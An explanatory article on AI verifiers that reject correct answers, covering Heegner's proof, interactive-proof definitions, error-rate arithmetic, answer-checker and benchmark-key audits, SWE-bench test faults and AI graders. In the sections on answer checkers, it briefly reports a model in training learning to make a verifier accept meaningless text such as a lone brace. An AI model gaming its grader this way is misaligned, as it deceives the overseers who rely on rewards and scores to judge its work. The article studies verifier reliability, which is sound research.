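# Verifiers That Reject Correct Answers: The Cost of Too Much Skepticism in AI Training and Oversight

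## What it means for a verifier to be too skeptical

A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores an answer. AI developers rely on verifiers in training, where the verdicts shape what a model learns, and in oversight, where they determine which outputs people trust. The verifier may be a program that compares an answer with a key, a suite of software tests, another AI model, a debate between two models, or a person. Any of these can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. Accepting wrong answers is the more familiar danger, since a model in training can learn to produce whatever wrong answers get through. But a verifier can also be too skeptical, which happens when the loss from rejecting correct answers outweighs the protection its strictness provides.

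People make the same mistake with one another, and mathematics has a well-documented case.

### Heegner's proof

In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a Berlin mathematician who had spent years in electronics and remained an outsider to the profession, published a solution to a problem that went back to Carl Friedrich Gauss. Ordinary whole numbers break into primes in exactly one way, as 12 does into 2 × 2 × 3. Factorization is often no longer unique when the number system also includes the square root of a negative number. With √−5, for instance, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Number theorists measure this failure with a "class number", which equals one when factorization is unique. Gauss knew of nine such systems with class number one and conjectured that there were no more. *The Gauss Class-Number Problems* (Stark, 2007) recounts that Heilbronn and Linfoot proved in 1934 that there could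 be at most one more. Heegner's paper showed that this tenth system does not exist.

Hardly anyone believed Heegner's proof. Bruno Schoeneberg (1954), reviewing *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* (title in English), reported that he found the proofs incomprehensible in several places. A 1963 conference in Boulder reaffirmed the view that Heegner was wrong. The usual complaint was that the proof relied on an unproved conjecture of the nineteenth-century mathematician Heinrich Weber. Harold Stark calls this "absolutely false", since Heegner used the conjecture elsewhere in the paper but not in this proof. Heegner died in 1965. Soon afterwards Alan Baker and Stark each published a solution, and Stark's led readers to return to the 1952 paper. By the end of the decade, several of them had shown that it was essentially correct.

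Heegner's paper was hard to check partly because it was terse and offered hints where readers needed proofs. It also drew on Weber's *Algebra*, a treatise on a theory that had been out of fashion for half a century. Birch (2004), in *Heegner Points*, writes that by 1952 nobody was left who knew the book well enough to appreciate what Heegner had done. At the decisive step, Heegner introduced some unfamiliar functions and asserted without proof that two of them take whole-number values at the points that matter. S. J. Patterson (2011), who wrote a second review of the paper nearly six decades after the first, identifies those functions as the main obstacle.

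Patterson thinks some of the skepticism was justified. The published literature on Weber's theory contained mistakes, and although mathematicians could confirm the results of earlier applications by other means, they could not do so here. But he also suspects that the leading German mathematicians would have tried harder with an established colleague's work.

The delay affected more than one theorem. The same paper contained a new way to construct rational solutions to certain cubic equations, known as elliptic curves. Birch describes that part as clearly correct, yet nobody saw that it contained the beginnings of a valuable method. Birch first read the paper in 1966, having heard that it was wrong. The "Heegner points" that came out of it later proved very useful.

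### Completeness and soundness

Theoretical computer science has exact terms for what the mathematicians of the 1950s lacked and what they were protecting. They come from the study of interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, introduced. In their model a prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a verifier that has limited time and can flip coins. They wanted three things from such a procedure: it should be possible to prove a true theorem, it should be impossible to prove a false one, and the checking should be easy however long the prover took to find the proof. The journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), contains the formal conditions. For every constant *k*, and for every statement whose length *n* is large enough:

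- **Completeness:** if the statement is true, the verifier accepts the honest prover's case with probability at least 1 − 1/*n*^*k*.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/*n*^*k*, whatever strategy the prover uses.

Soundness must hold against every possible prover, however deceptive, while completeness only requires that one honest prover, following the right procedure, can get a true statement accepted. A true statement that is presented badly therefore has no guarantee of acceptance.

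An example from the same work shows that a weak verifier can have both properties. Suppose the prover claims that a number *y* is not a square modulo *x*, meaning that no square number leaves the same remainder as *y* when divided by *x*. The verifier cannot check this alone, so it picks a random number *z*, secretly flips a coin, and sends the prover the remainder of either *z*² or *z*² × *y*, depending on the coin. The prover must say how the coin landed. If the claim is true, one kind of message is a square and the other is not, so a powerful prover is right every time. If the claim is false, both kinds are random squares and the prover can only guess. After twenty rounds, the verifier accepts a false claim about one time in a million and still always accepts a true one.

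AI verifiers have no such guarantees. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI applied the two definitions to language models. A larger model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a smaller one judged them. The team settled for approximations because neither models nor people are perfectly complete or sound in informal domains. The verifier should accept a high share of a helpful prover's correct solutions and rarely accept wrong solutions that a "sneaky" prover has built to fool it. This depends on what they call legibility, which is how easily a weaker verifier can follow and check an answer.

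### The error rates

Once both properties are matters of degree, they need numbers. A correct answer that the verifier rejects is a false negative, and a wrong answer that it accepts is a false positive. Take an invented verifier and 1,000 answers, of which 400 are correct:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 300 | 100 (false negatives) | 400 |
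| Wrong answers | 30 (false positives) | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these cells:

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | share of correct answers that the verifier accepts | 300 / 400 | 75% |
| False-negative rate | share of correct answers that it rejects | 100 / 400 | 25% |
| True negative rate (TNR) | share of wrong answers that it rejects | 570 / 600 | 95% |
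| False-positive rate | share of wrong answers that it accepts | 30 / 600 | 5% |
| Youden's J | TPR minus the false-positive rate | 0.75 − 0.05 | 0.70 |
| False omission rate | share of rejected answers that were correct | 100 / 670 | 14.9% |

Medical researchers call the TPR sensitivity and the TNR specificity. Youden's J also comes from medicine, where W. J. Youden proposed it in 1950 as a single measure of how good a diagnostic test is. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts everything or rejects everything has a J of 0, because its verdicts give no information about which answers are right. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that a medical test with a J below 0 gives misleading results. For a verifier, a negative J means that acceptance is a sign that the answer is wrong.

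The false-negative rate and the false omission rate are easy to confuse because both have the same numerator, here the 100 rejected correct answers. The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that are rejected, while the false omission rate is the share of rejected answers that are correct. The false omission rate therefore depends heavily on how many answers are correct. If the same verifier, which rejects 25% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, grades 1,000 answers to easy questions and 900 are correct, it rejects 225 correct answers and 95 wrong ones, for a false omission rate of 70%. If only 40 of the 1,000 answers are correct, it rejects 10 correct answers and 912 wrong ones, and the rate is 1.1%.

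So a low false omission rate may mean only that the model rarely answers correctly. Confusing it with the false negative rate, the share of all correct answers that the verifier rejects, matters in practice because auditors often start from the rejected answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, cites one such audit, in which 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected answers were correct. That figure is a false omission rate, and the false negative rate can't be calculated from it alone.

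The invented batches hold the verifier's error rates fixed, but in practice the TPR can fall when the questions get harder, and the false-positive rate depends on who wrote the wrong answers. A judge that catches most ordinary mistakes may still approve a reply written to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi mention AI judges that approved a reply consisting of a single colon. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary mistakes is therefore weak evidence of soundness.

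### How verdicts train a model

Five kinds of verifier matter most here. An **answer checker** extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a key, using text rules, numerical tolerances or symbolic algebra. A **test suite** runs a program and checks what it does. A **reward model** is trained to output a score, often from examples of human preferences. An **AI judge** is a language model instructed to grade. Sometimes it is given the correct answer, and when it isn't, it is called a reference-free grader. The fifth kind is a **human reviewer**.

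In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic verifier checks each answer and supplies the reward. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same question, and the verifier gives each one a reward *r*, usually 1 or 0. Group relative policy optimization, a widely used algorithm, then computes each answer's advantage, *A* = (*r* − group mean) / (group standard deviation + *ε*), where *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers that scored above the group mean, which have a positive advantage, more likely and answers that scored below it less likely.

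Suppose the policy writes eight answers, two of them correct, and the verifier accepts only one of the two. The group's mean reward is 0.125 and its standard deviation is about 0.33. The accepted answer gets an advantage of about +2.65. The other seven, including the rejected correct answer, each get about −0.38, so training pushes that correct answer down as hard as the six wrong ones. If the verifier rejects both correct answers, all eight rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

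With the verifier from the table, a correct answer receives an average reward of 0.75 and a wrong one 0.05. The difference, 0.70, is Youden's J, the average signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi show that J scales the signal in this way as long as the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. The scaling is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the group's mean reward. Dividing by the standard deviation as well adds another factor.

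### Three reasons for rejecting a correct answer

Sometimes a verifier rejects a correct answer because the answer key writes it in a different form. If the key contains "0.5" and the model writes "1/2", a program that only compares text finds no match.

Sometimes the answer key or the test is wrong. The person who wrote the key may have made an arithmetic mistake, or a software test may require a detail that the task didn't specify. The verifier then rejects a correct answer even though it is working as designed.

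Sometimes the verifier cannot follow or confirm a correct answer because the proof is too long, the method is strange, or the problem is beyond what the verifier could solve. Heegner's paper is mostly an example of this, though his antiquated vocabulary also gave readers some trouble like that in the "1/2" example. The difficulty of the problem matters a great deal. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a reference-free grader rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

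All three have the same effect on the policy update. The advantage formula includes the reward but not the reason for it, so a correct answer gets a reward of zero whether the checker mishandled its formatting or failed to understand a sophisticated proof.

The causes of false rejection differ in what it takes to fix them. Engineers can write a better parser or correct the answer key without making the verifier easier to fool, provided they are careful. Without that care, a verifier can accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a checking routine that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or more. A verifier that cannot follow an answer is harder to fix, because the skepticism that makes it reject a strange but correct proof also protects it from accepting a strange and wrong one, and it may not be able to tell the two apart. This is the central problem of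 excess skepticism, and the only one of these cases where completeness and soundness conflict.

### Why strictness costs correct answers

Many verifiers produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Suppose the invented verifier scores its 1,000 answers between 0 and 1, and its owner can choose where to draw the line:

| Accept if the score is at least | Correct answers accepted (of 400) | Wrong answers accepted (of 600) | TPR | False-positive rate | J |
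|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 360 | 120 | 90% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 30 | 75% | 5% | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 6 | 45% | 1% | 0.44 |

Hardening a verifier means changing it so that wrong or manipulative answers get past it less often. The simplest way to do this is to raise the acceptance threshold, which can only remove answers from the accepted set. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 rejects 90 more wrong answers and 60 more correct ones. Moving it from 0.7 to 0.9 rejects another 24 wrong answers and another 120 correct ones. As long as the scores stay fixed, a higher threshold improves soundness without reducing completeness only if the answers scoring between the old and new thresholds are all wrong.

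The thresholds 0.5 and 0.7 have the same J but would suit very different purposes. J weights the two error rates equally, and whether that is appropriate depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (2025) makes the same point about medical tests, where deciding which error matters more is a clinical judgment rather than a statistical one.

A better verifier scores answers differently, ranking correct ones above wrong ones more reliably. Some threshold might then accept 360 of the 400 correct answers and only 12 of the 600 wrong ones, which is more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the old verifier accepted at 0.7. The improvement can come from more knowledge, more time or a better test, as in the coin-flipping protocol, where extra rounds catch more false claims without rejecting any true ones. Changing how the answer is written can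 also help, as when someone rewrites a proof so that others can follow it.

Mathematicians came to accept Heegner's proof by both routes. Birch applied the same standard of proof as everyone else, but he read Weber first, despite his poor German, and by the end of 1967 he had decided that Heegner was right. Birch, Deuring and Stark then showed, as Patterson explains, that a different argument could avoid the troublesome functions, so other mathematicians could check the result without reading Weber.

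## Answer checkers and tests that reject correct answers

Rule-based answer checkers and test suites are the simplest verifiers in AI training. They reject correct answers because of simple problems, such as a stray period or a mistake in the answer key, rather than a failure to follow an argument, as happened with Heegner's readers. Most of these rejections do nothing to keep wrong answers from being accepted.

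### How a checker loses a correct answer

Suppose a model solves a probability problem correctly and ends its response with "So the answer is 1/2." A rule-based checker has to find the answer in that text, remove formatting differences, and decide whether the result matches the answer key. An error at any of these steps can make it reject the correct answer.

Answer checkers rely on a convention to find the model's answer, such as putting it in a box or giving one letter from A to D, and they usually mark a response wrong if it breaks the convention. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested 49 versions of language models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, and limited each reply to 16 tokens (word fragments). It counted a reply as wrong if its program found no letter. Most of these replies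 came from wordy models that hit the limit mid-sentence, and some of those models may well have answered correctly with more room. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can change scores on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by up to ten points.

The next step, normalization, removes differences that carry no meaning, such as extra spaces, but a single character can still make a checker reject a correct answer. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested Math-Verify, a widely used checking library from the company Hugging Face. With its default settings, the library accepts one half written as a fraction in LaTeX, the typesetting language that models use for mathematics, but rejects the same fraction followed by a period.

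The checker then compares the model's answer with the key, and it can fail to match "1/2" with "0.5". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives less trivial cases. One question asks for the number of points where the diagonals of an *n*-sided polygon cross. The key uses the notation for the number of ways to choose 4 things from *n*, and the model wrote out the formula for that number, *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24. In another case, the key is π/4 and the model answered 45°. A program can use algebra to match the polygon answers if it recognizes the key's notation. To match the angles, it also has to know that one is in radians and the other in degrees.

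### How often this happens

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets that developers use for training, and collected answers from several models. They gave GPT-4o the question, the answer key and the extracted answer, and used it to label whether each answer matched the key. Its labels agreed closely with human annotators' on a sample of 1,000. The team then ran three popular checkers on the answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

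Nearly everything the checkers accepted in mathematics was correct. Their precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct, was at least 99%. Their recall, which is another name for the TPR, was lower:

| Checker | Mathematics, average of four datasets | Hardest mathematics dataset | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mostly text matching) | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
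| Hugging Face | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The general-science questions also cover subjects such as finance, and their answers come in less regular forms. On these, even the best checker rejected 42% of the correct answers.

Recall also fell as the models got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to strong models solving harder questions that weaker models can't, because the answers to those questions tend to be more complicated to write. If they are right, a checker that seems adequate when developers choose it will reject a larger share of correct answers as the model improves during training.

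Wrongful rejections also cluster by question. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among a verifier's failures on eight answers to the same question, although the question's difficulty may explain part of it. A verifier that rejects one correct answer to a question is therefore more likely to reject the others, and when it rejects all of them, the policy learns nothing from that question.

A second check can recover much of the loss. Huang and colleagues had a small language model trained for verification recheck the answers that the Hugging Face checker had rejected. On the hardest mathematics dataset, recall rose from 0.88 to 0.98, while precision fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. But those figures come from a fixed set of ordinary answers. When the team used a different small model in the same role during training, the model being trained learned to make it accept meaningless text, sometimes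 as little as a single opening brace.

### Xin's audit

In these measurements, a person or GPT-4o has to decide which rejected answers were correct. Xin's audit, from September 2026, avoids this by taking answers from the key and changing only how they are written. If the key is 1/2, adding a period or writing 2/4 doesn't change its value, so a checker that rejects either version has made a mistake.

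Xin gathered 4,990 answers from standard mathematics datasets and from a synthetic supplement, which was necessary because sets and intervals hardly ever appear in the real data. To these Xin applied 43 kinds of rewriting. Some preserved the meaning, some deliberately changed it, and others tested matters of convention, such as whether the checker copes with a box or a unit. Four checker configurations produced 307,420 verdicts in all. On the rewrites that preserved the meaning, they did as follows:

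| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 28,570 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Three-stage cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX (default) | 31,266 | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

The totals differ because Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewriting that its design covers. This is fair to the programmers, but it overstates how many correct answers some of the programs accept. The text normalizer's 95.2% acceptance rate excludes 2,696 sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejected. Recalculated from Xin's figures over all 31,266 equivalent rewrites, the normalizer's acceptance rate is about 87%, and that of Math-Verify's plain-expression setting is about 42%. The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on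 49.9% of the rewrites, so a benchmark score can depend heavily on a setting that papers seldom report.

The "no verdict" column separates crashes from rejections because they are different faults. The cascade tries an exact text match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra. It accepted every equivalent rewrite on which it reached a verdict, and failed to parse the rest. Counting crashes as rejections would also give a checker that crashed on every wrong answer a perfect true negative rate (TNR). If the training run scores a crash as zero, however, the policy receives the same reward as it would for a rejection.

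The cascade also makes the off-by-one mistake described earlier. It tolerates a relative difference of one part in 10,000, and 10,001 differs from 10,000 by exactly that much.

Spacing and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's default setting and 74.1% in its plain-expression setting. Hugging Face had reported that one checking setup accepts only about 94% of its own answer keys, and had blamed the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. Xin concludes that the problem is mostly careless text handling, which is far easier to fix. It would be a stretch to apply the 93% to real training runs, though, because spacing and punctuation changes made up half of the equivalent rewrites in the test. The default setting rejected these rewrites and rewritten sets at similar rates (37.2% and 37.5%), but the test contained 15,704 spacing and punctuation rewrites and only 634 sets.

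Xin acknowledges that real models don't produce every variant equally often. The results therefore aren't necessarily a lower bound on the false-negative rates that other researchers measure on real outputs, although Xin describes them as one. Math-Verify's default setting rejected 20% of Xin's rewrites, but Huang and colleagues found that the same library, perhaps with other settings, rejected between 5% and 12% of the correct mathematics answers that a model wrote.

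A more basic limit is that every rewrite starts from the key, so the audit tests only the expected answer in different forms. It can't show whether the checker would accept a correct answer that differs in substance, such as a different counterexample or a second valid solution where the key lists only one. It also can't detect a wrong key, because a rewrite of a wrong answer is still wrong.

How often a key omits a valid answer seems to depend on the task. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch puzzles in which one word has to fit three clues. Puzzle-writers work hard to leave only one solution. After a first round of corrections, a review of 532 more rejected answers, each given at least six times, found only three that deserved to count as correct. Omissions are more common in other tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as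 deliberate noise in training. Of those answers, 16.4% were correct and had been rejected because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

### Wrong answer keys

When an answer key is wrong, the checker rejects the correct answer and accepts a particular wrong one, so training rewards the model for reproducing the mistake. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) reprints an MMLU question that asks which biotic factor (one involving living things) could affect a population's growth. The key lists the destruction of the ozone layer as the answer, so the correct choice, a sudden reduction in the animals' food, counts as an error.

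*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions contain errors. In virology, the worst subject, 57% of the questions examined had errors, including 33% with a wrong answer key. The other errors included unclear questions and questions with several correct answers.

In a preprint of December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used models to find more wrong answer keys. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, and it differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the models were right on 61 of those 63. The other six remain unresolved. One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone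 imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall. The models correctly answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, because the purchase raises consumption by as much as it lowers net exports.

Those 69 questions were the most suspicious in the set, so the 63 wrong keys among them are a poor guide to the error rate in MMLU as a whole. The method also misses many errors, since the twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the 85 keys in the comparison that the 2024 reviewers had already corrected. The 29 new errors bring the total to at least 114 wrong keys, or about 2% of the questions.

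When models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, the key is worth checking, but their agreement doesn't prove it wrong. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) points out that models may share a gap in their knowledge or misread a question in the same way. The researchers checked three disputed questions by hand and found independent evidence that the answer key was wrong for only one of them.

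Many disputed questions have no clear answer. *From Small to Large* (2026), an audit of a medical benchmark, used Claude Opus 5.5 to review the answer keys of 612 questions, most of which models had missed or disagreed about. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then examined every objection, and 125 questions stayed flagged. Of the 60 flagged questions on which the leading models had disagreed, only four had a wrong key, two had an outdated key, 15 had an equally defensible alternative answer, and 39 were ambiguous or flawed. Removing all 125 raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed their ranking. The flagged questions therefore matter little for comparing models, but they matter more for training, because the policy still receives the wrong reward on each of them.

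Bad answer keys also account for a growing share of failures as models improve, because a model that solves every question with a sound key will fail only on the rest. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found this pattern in a benchmark of questions about pictures, each of which ten people had answered. At most three of the ten had given the official answer for 13% of all questions, compared with 53% of the questions that every model failed. For one question, the official answer was "dissecting worm", which two of the ten people had written, and the models' rejected answers included "examining specimen".

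### Tests that require more than the task

Two correct programs can look nothing alike, so code verifiers check what a program does. SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark, gives a model a real problem report from an open-source project and the code from before the fix. The model's solution counts only if it passes hidden tests, some of which the project's developers wrote to go with their own fix. The developers wrote those tests to check one particular change and had no reason to make sure the tests would accept other correct solutions.

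OpenAI tried to deal with this in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and 500 of the tasks became SWE-bench Verified. But in February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described a second audit, of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and 59.4% of the tasks turned out to have serious faults:

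| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests enforce implementation details that the task didn't specify | 35.5% |
| Tests check for extra functionality that the task didn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the report given to the model. A working solution that gives the function another name crashes the tests before they check anything. In another task, the developers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three, but the model sees the report on only one of them.

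Together, the two main faults affect about 75 of the audited tasks, or 54.3%. OpenAI chose the audited tasks because its model kept failing them, so this isn't the rate for the whole benchmark. If none of the other 362 tasks had such a fault, the overall rate would be 15%.

Tests like these can also reward a model for having seen the original fix. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not explicitly mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

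OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspect, AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final call, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Engineers reviewed the same tasks, with five engineers per task, and counted 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

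Some of these tasks have tests that check too little, so they pass incomplete solutions rather than reject correct ones. This was the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. Subtracting these leaves 23.3% and 24.7%, so by either count a little under a quarter of the tasks have a fault that can make a correct solution fail. In these tasks, the tests are too strict, the instructions omit something the tests require, or the instructions are misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for a single space where the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

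In *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*, the software company Faros examined 152 solutions that had failed SWE-Bench Pro's tests but had scored highly with Faros' own AI judge. About 23% were valid solutions with a different design from the official fix. Another 47% were near misses that had the right idea but contained an incidental error, such as a broken import, and the tests correctly failed those. Faros sells this kind of scoring and used AI models to classify the solutions, but it also attributed about a fifth of the disagreements to its own judge's mistakes.

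Other audits found more leniency than strictness. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about 100 randomly chosen tasks, reports that the tests' most common fault was checking too little. One task requires that users be able to register without an email address, but its tests always supply one. The difference from OpenAI's result may come from how each audit selected tasks. OpenAI's filter used records of failed attempts, which are useful for finding tests that are too strict but not for finding ones that accept bad work.

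*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that the tests in SWE-bench Verified are too lenient. Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stronger tests, which rejected 19.78% of 11,041 solutions that the original tests had accepted. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that code tests, unlike rule-based answer checkers, err mostly by accepting wrong solutions.

A single test suite can both reject correct answers and accept wrong ones, for example by requiring a particular function name but never testing the behavior that the task asked for. Adding tests helps only if they check the right things. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, most of the repair tests that language models wrote rejected even the official solution.

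## Why graders without an answer key reject correct answers to hard problems

An answer checker needs an answer key, and many of the questions developers care about don't have one. Nobody knows the answer to an open research problem, and writing keys for thousands of new questions takes experts a long time. Developers therefore often use a reference-free grader, an AI judge that is given only the question and the response. This grader can easily recognize that "1/2" equals "0.5", but it may reject a correct answer because the problem is too hard for it.

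### Solving the problem and comparing answers

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a typical prompt to instruct a language model to act as an impartial judge, identify any mistakes in the response, explain its thinking and finish with a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". They didn't specify how to find the mistakes. A grader could check the response line by line, but in the cases Zhou and colleagues examined, graders tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the two answers.

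In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and then Bob moves a random ball from his bag to hers. What is the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents? After Alice's move, Bob has six balls, two of them the same color, and the bags will match if he gives back either of those two, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3.

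A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, correctly answered 1/3. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4o, accepted that Bob had six balls to choose from and that two of them would work. It then gave 1/5 as the correct probability and rejected the model's answer. Its explanation was that only one of the six balls would work, which contradicts its earlier count and would give 1/6, not 1/5.

A little algebra shows what this way of grading leads to. Imagine a grader that only solves the question and accepts any response that matches its own answer. Let *s* be the probability that it solves the question correctly. Let *m* be the probability that, when both the grader and the response are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. If the grader works out its answer independently of the response, then:

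- TPR = *s*
- False-positive rate = (1 − *s*) × *m*
- J = *s* − (1 − *s*) × *m*

When the answer can be any number, two wrong answers rarely match, so *m* is close to zero and the grader accepts almost no wrong answers. But if it can solve only 40% of the questions, it rejects 60% of the correct answers. This makes it very skeptical, even though nobody set a strict threshold or told it to be careful.

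The problem is worse on multiple-choice questions. With three options, two of them wrong, *m* is about one half, and J drops below zero once the grader solves fewer than a third of the questions. Zhou and colleagues found that some graders did worse than guessing on hard reasoning questions, and they offer the same explanation. With ten options, *m* is only about 1/9, so even a grader that never finds the right answer has a J of about −0.11.

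### What happens as problems get harder

Real graders don't work this mechanically, so it takes experiments to find out how often they reject correct answers. Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Salesforce AI Research, had 15 models both write and grade answers. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The 4,444 problems came from eight benchmarks on mathematics, one on college-level knowledge, and three on reasoning in ordinary language. The team hid the known correct answers from the graders and used them to score the graders' verdicts.

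Every model attempted every problem 64 times, and the team measured each problem's difficulty by the average success rate across models. From each set of 64 responses they picked eight, with four correct and four wrong where possible, and had all 15 models grade them. When Math-Verify rejected a mathematics answer, they also checked it with other programs and two language models, to avoid mistakes like those in the previous section.

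They then divided the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. In all three subject areas, the TPR rose steadily from the hardest quarter to the easiest, while the TNR showed no consistent trend. The TPR also varied more among hard problems.

The trend in the TPR held up when the team changed the experiment. It appeared both with a prompt that told the grader to solve the problem first and with one that told it to check each step. It also appeared when the team estimated difficulty without an answer key, from how much a small model's eight attempts disagreed. A much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, showed the same trend, as did two reasoning models that think at length before giving a verdict. Unlike the other graders, the reasoning models also caught fewer wrong answers on harder problems.

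The rejection rates that Gupta and Joshi give, 49% for the hardest quarter and 0.6% for the easiest, come from this study. These rates probably describe GPT-4o alone, because Zhou and colleagues counted false negatives by difficulty in an analysis of that model's verdicts. They sampled 5,000 correct responses at each difficulty level for that analysis.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the best current models would solve many of the problems it couldn't, so 49% is a poor estimate of how a current grader would do on the same problems. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed work published up to September 2026, still take their figures on difficulty from this study. The pattern seems more likely to last than the number, because different problems are hard for a stronger grader, and people will want to use it on those.

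### Whether a stronger grader helps

Zhou and colleagues measured a model's accuracy as a grader by averaging its TPR and TNR, so that guessing scores 0.5. On problems of medium difficulty, accuracy rose almost linearly with the model's ability to solve them, but on hard problems it leveled off early, at around 0.65 in mathematics.

On problems that had been solved in 20% to 30% of attempts, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both graded with an accuracy of about 0.7. The researchers suspect that a model has to be quite good at solving a kind of problem before getting better at solving it improves its grading. None of the models they tested was that good at the hardest problems, so the experiment can't show how much better a model that had mastered them would grade.

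Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study at New York University, *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, with 37 models and nine benchmarks. Larger graders consistently rejected fewer correct answers. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers followed a less regular pattern, but it often rose with size. A developer who replaces a small grader with a larger one may therefore reject fewer correct answers but accept more wrong ones.

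Both studies also measured how useful a grader is, using the share of correct answers among those it accepted. Lu and colleagues define "verifier gain" as that share minus the share of correct answers before grading. For the invented verifier from the first section, which accepted 300 correct answers and 30 wrong ones from a batch that was 40% correct, the gain is 91% − 40%, or 51 percentage points. But a verifier that accepted 30 correct answers and three wrong ones from that batch would have the same gain, despite rejecting 370 of the 400 correct answers.

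The measure suits the system Lu and colleagues had in mind, which keeps producing answers until the grader accepts one. A wrongful rejection there leads to another attempt rather than a wrong result. The measure is less suitable if the model rarely finds a correct answer, or if the system has to stop after a few attempts. On hard problems, a grader can score very well on this measure while rejecting most of the correct answers it is given.

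### How much the grader's own mistakes explain

To test whether graders reject correct answers because they compare them with their own wrong solutions, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to search GPT-4o's written explanations for mistakes in full or partial solutions that GPT-4o had worked out itself. Such mistakes became more common as the problems got harder, and on hard problems they appeared in 39.1% of the false negatives.

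That is a large share, but more than half of the false negatives remain unexplained, even though the test generously counted partial and implied solutions. A mistake in the explanation also may not have caused the rejection, because the grader may have reached its verdict for some other reason and then produced a bad argument for it.

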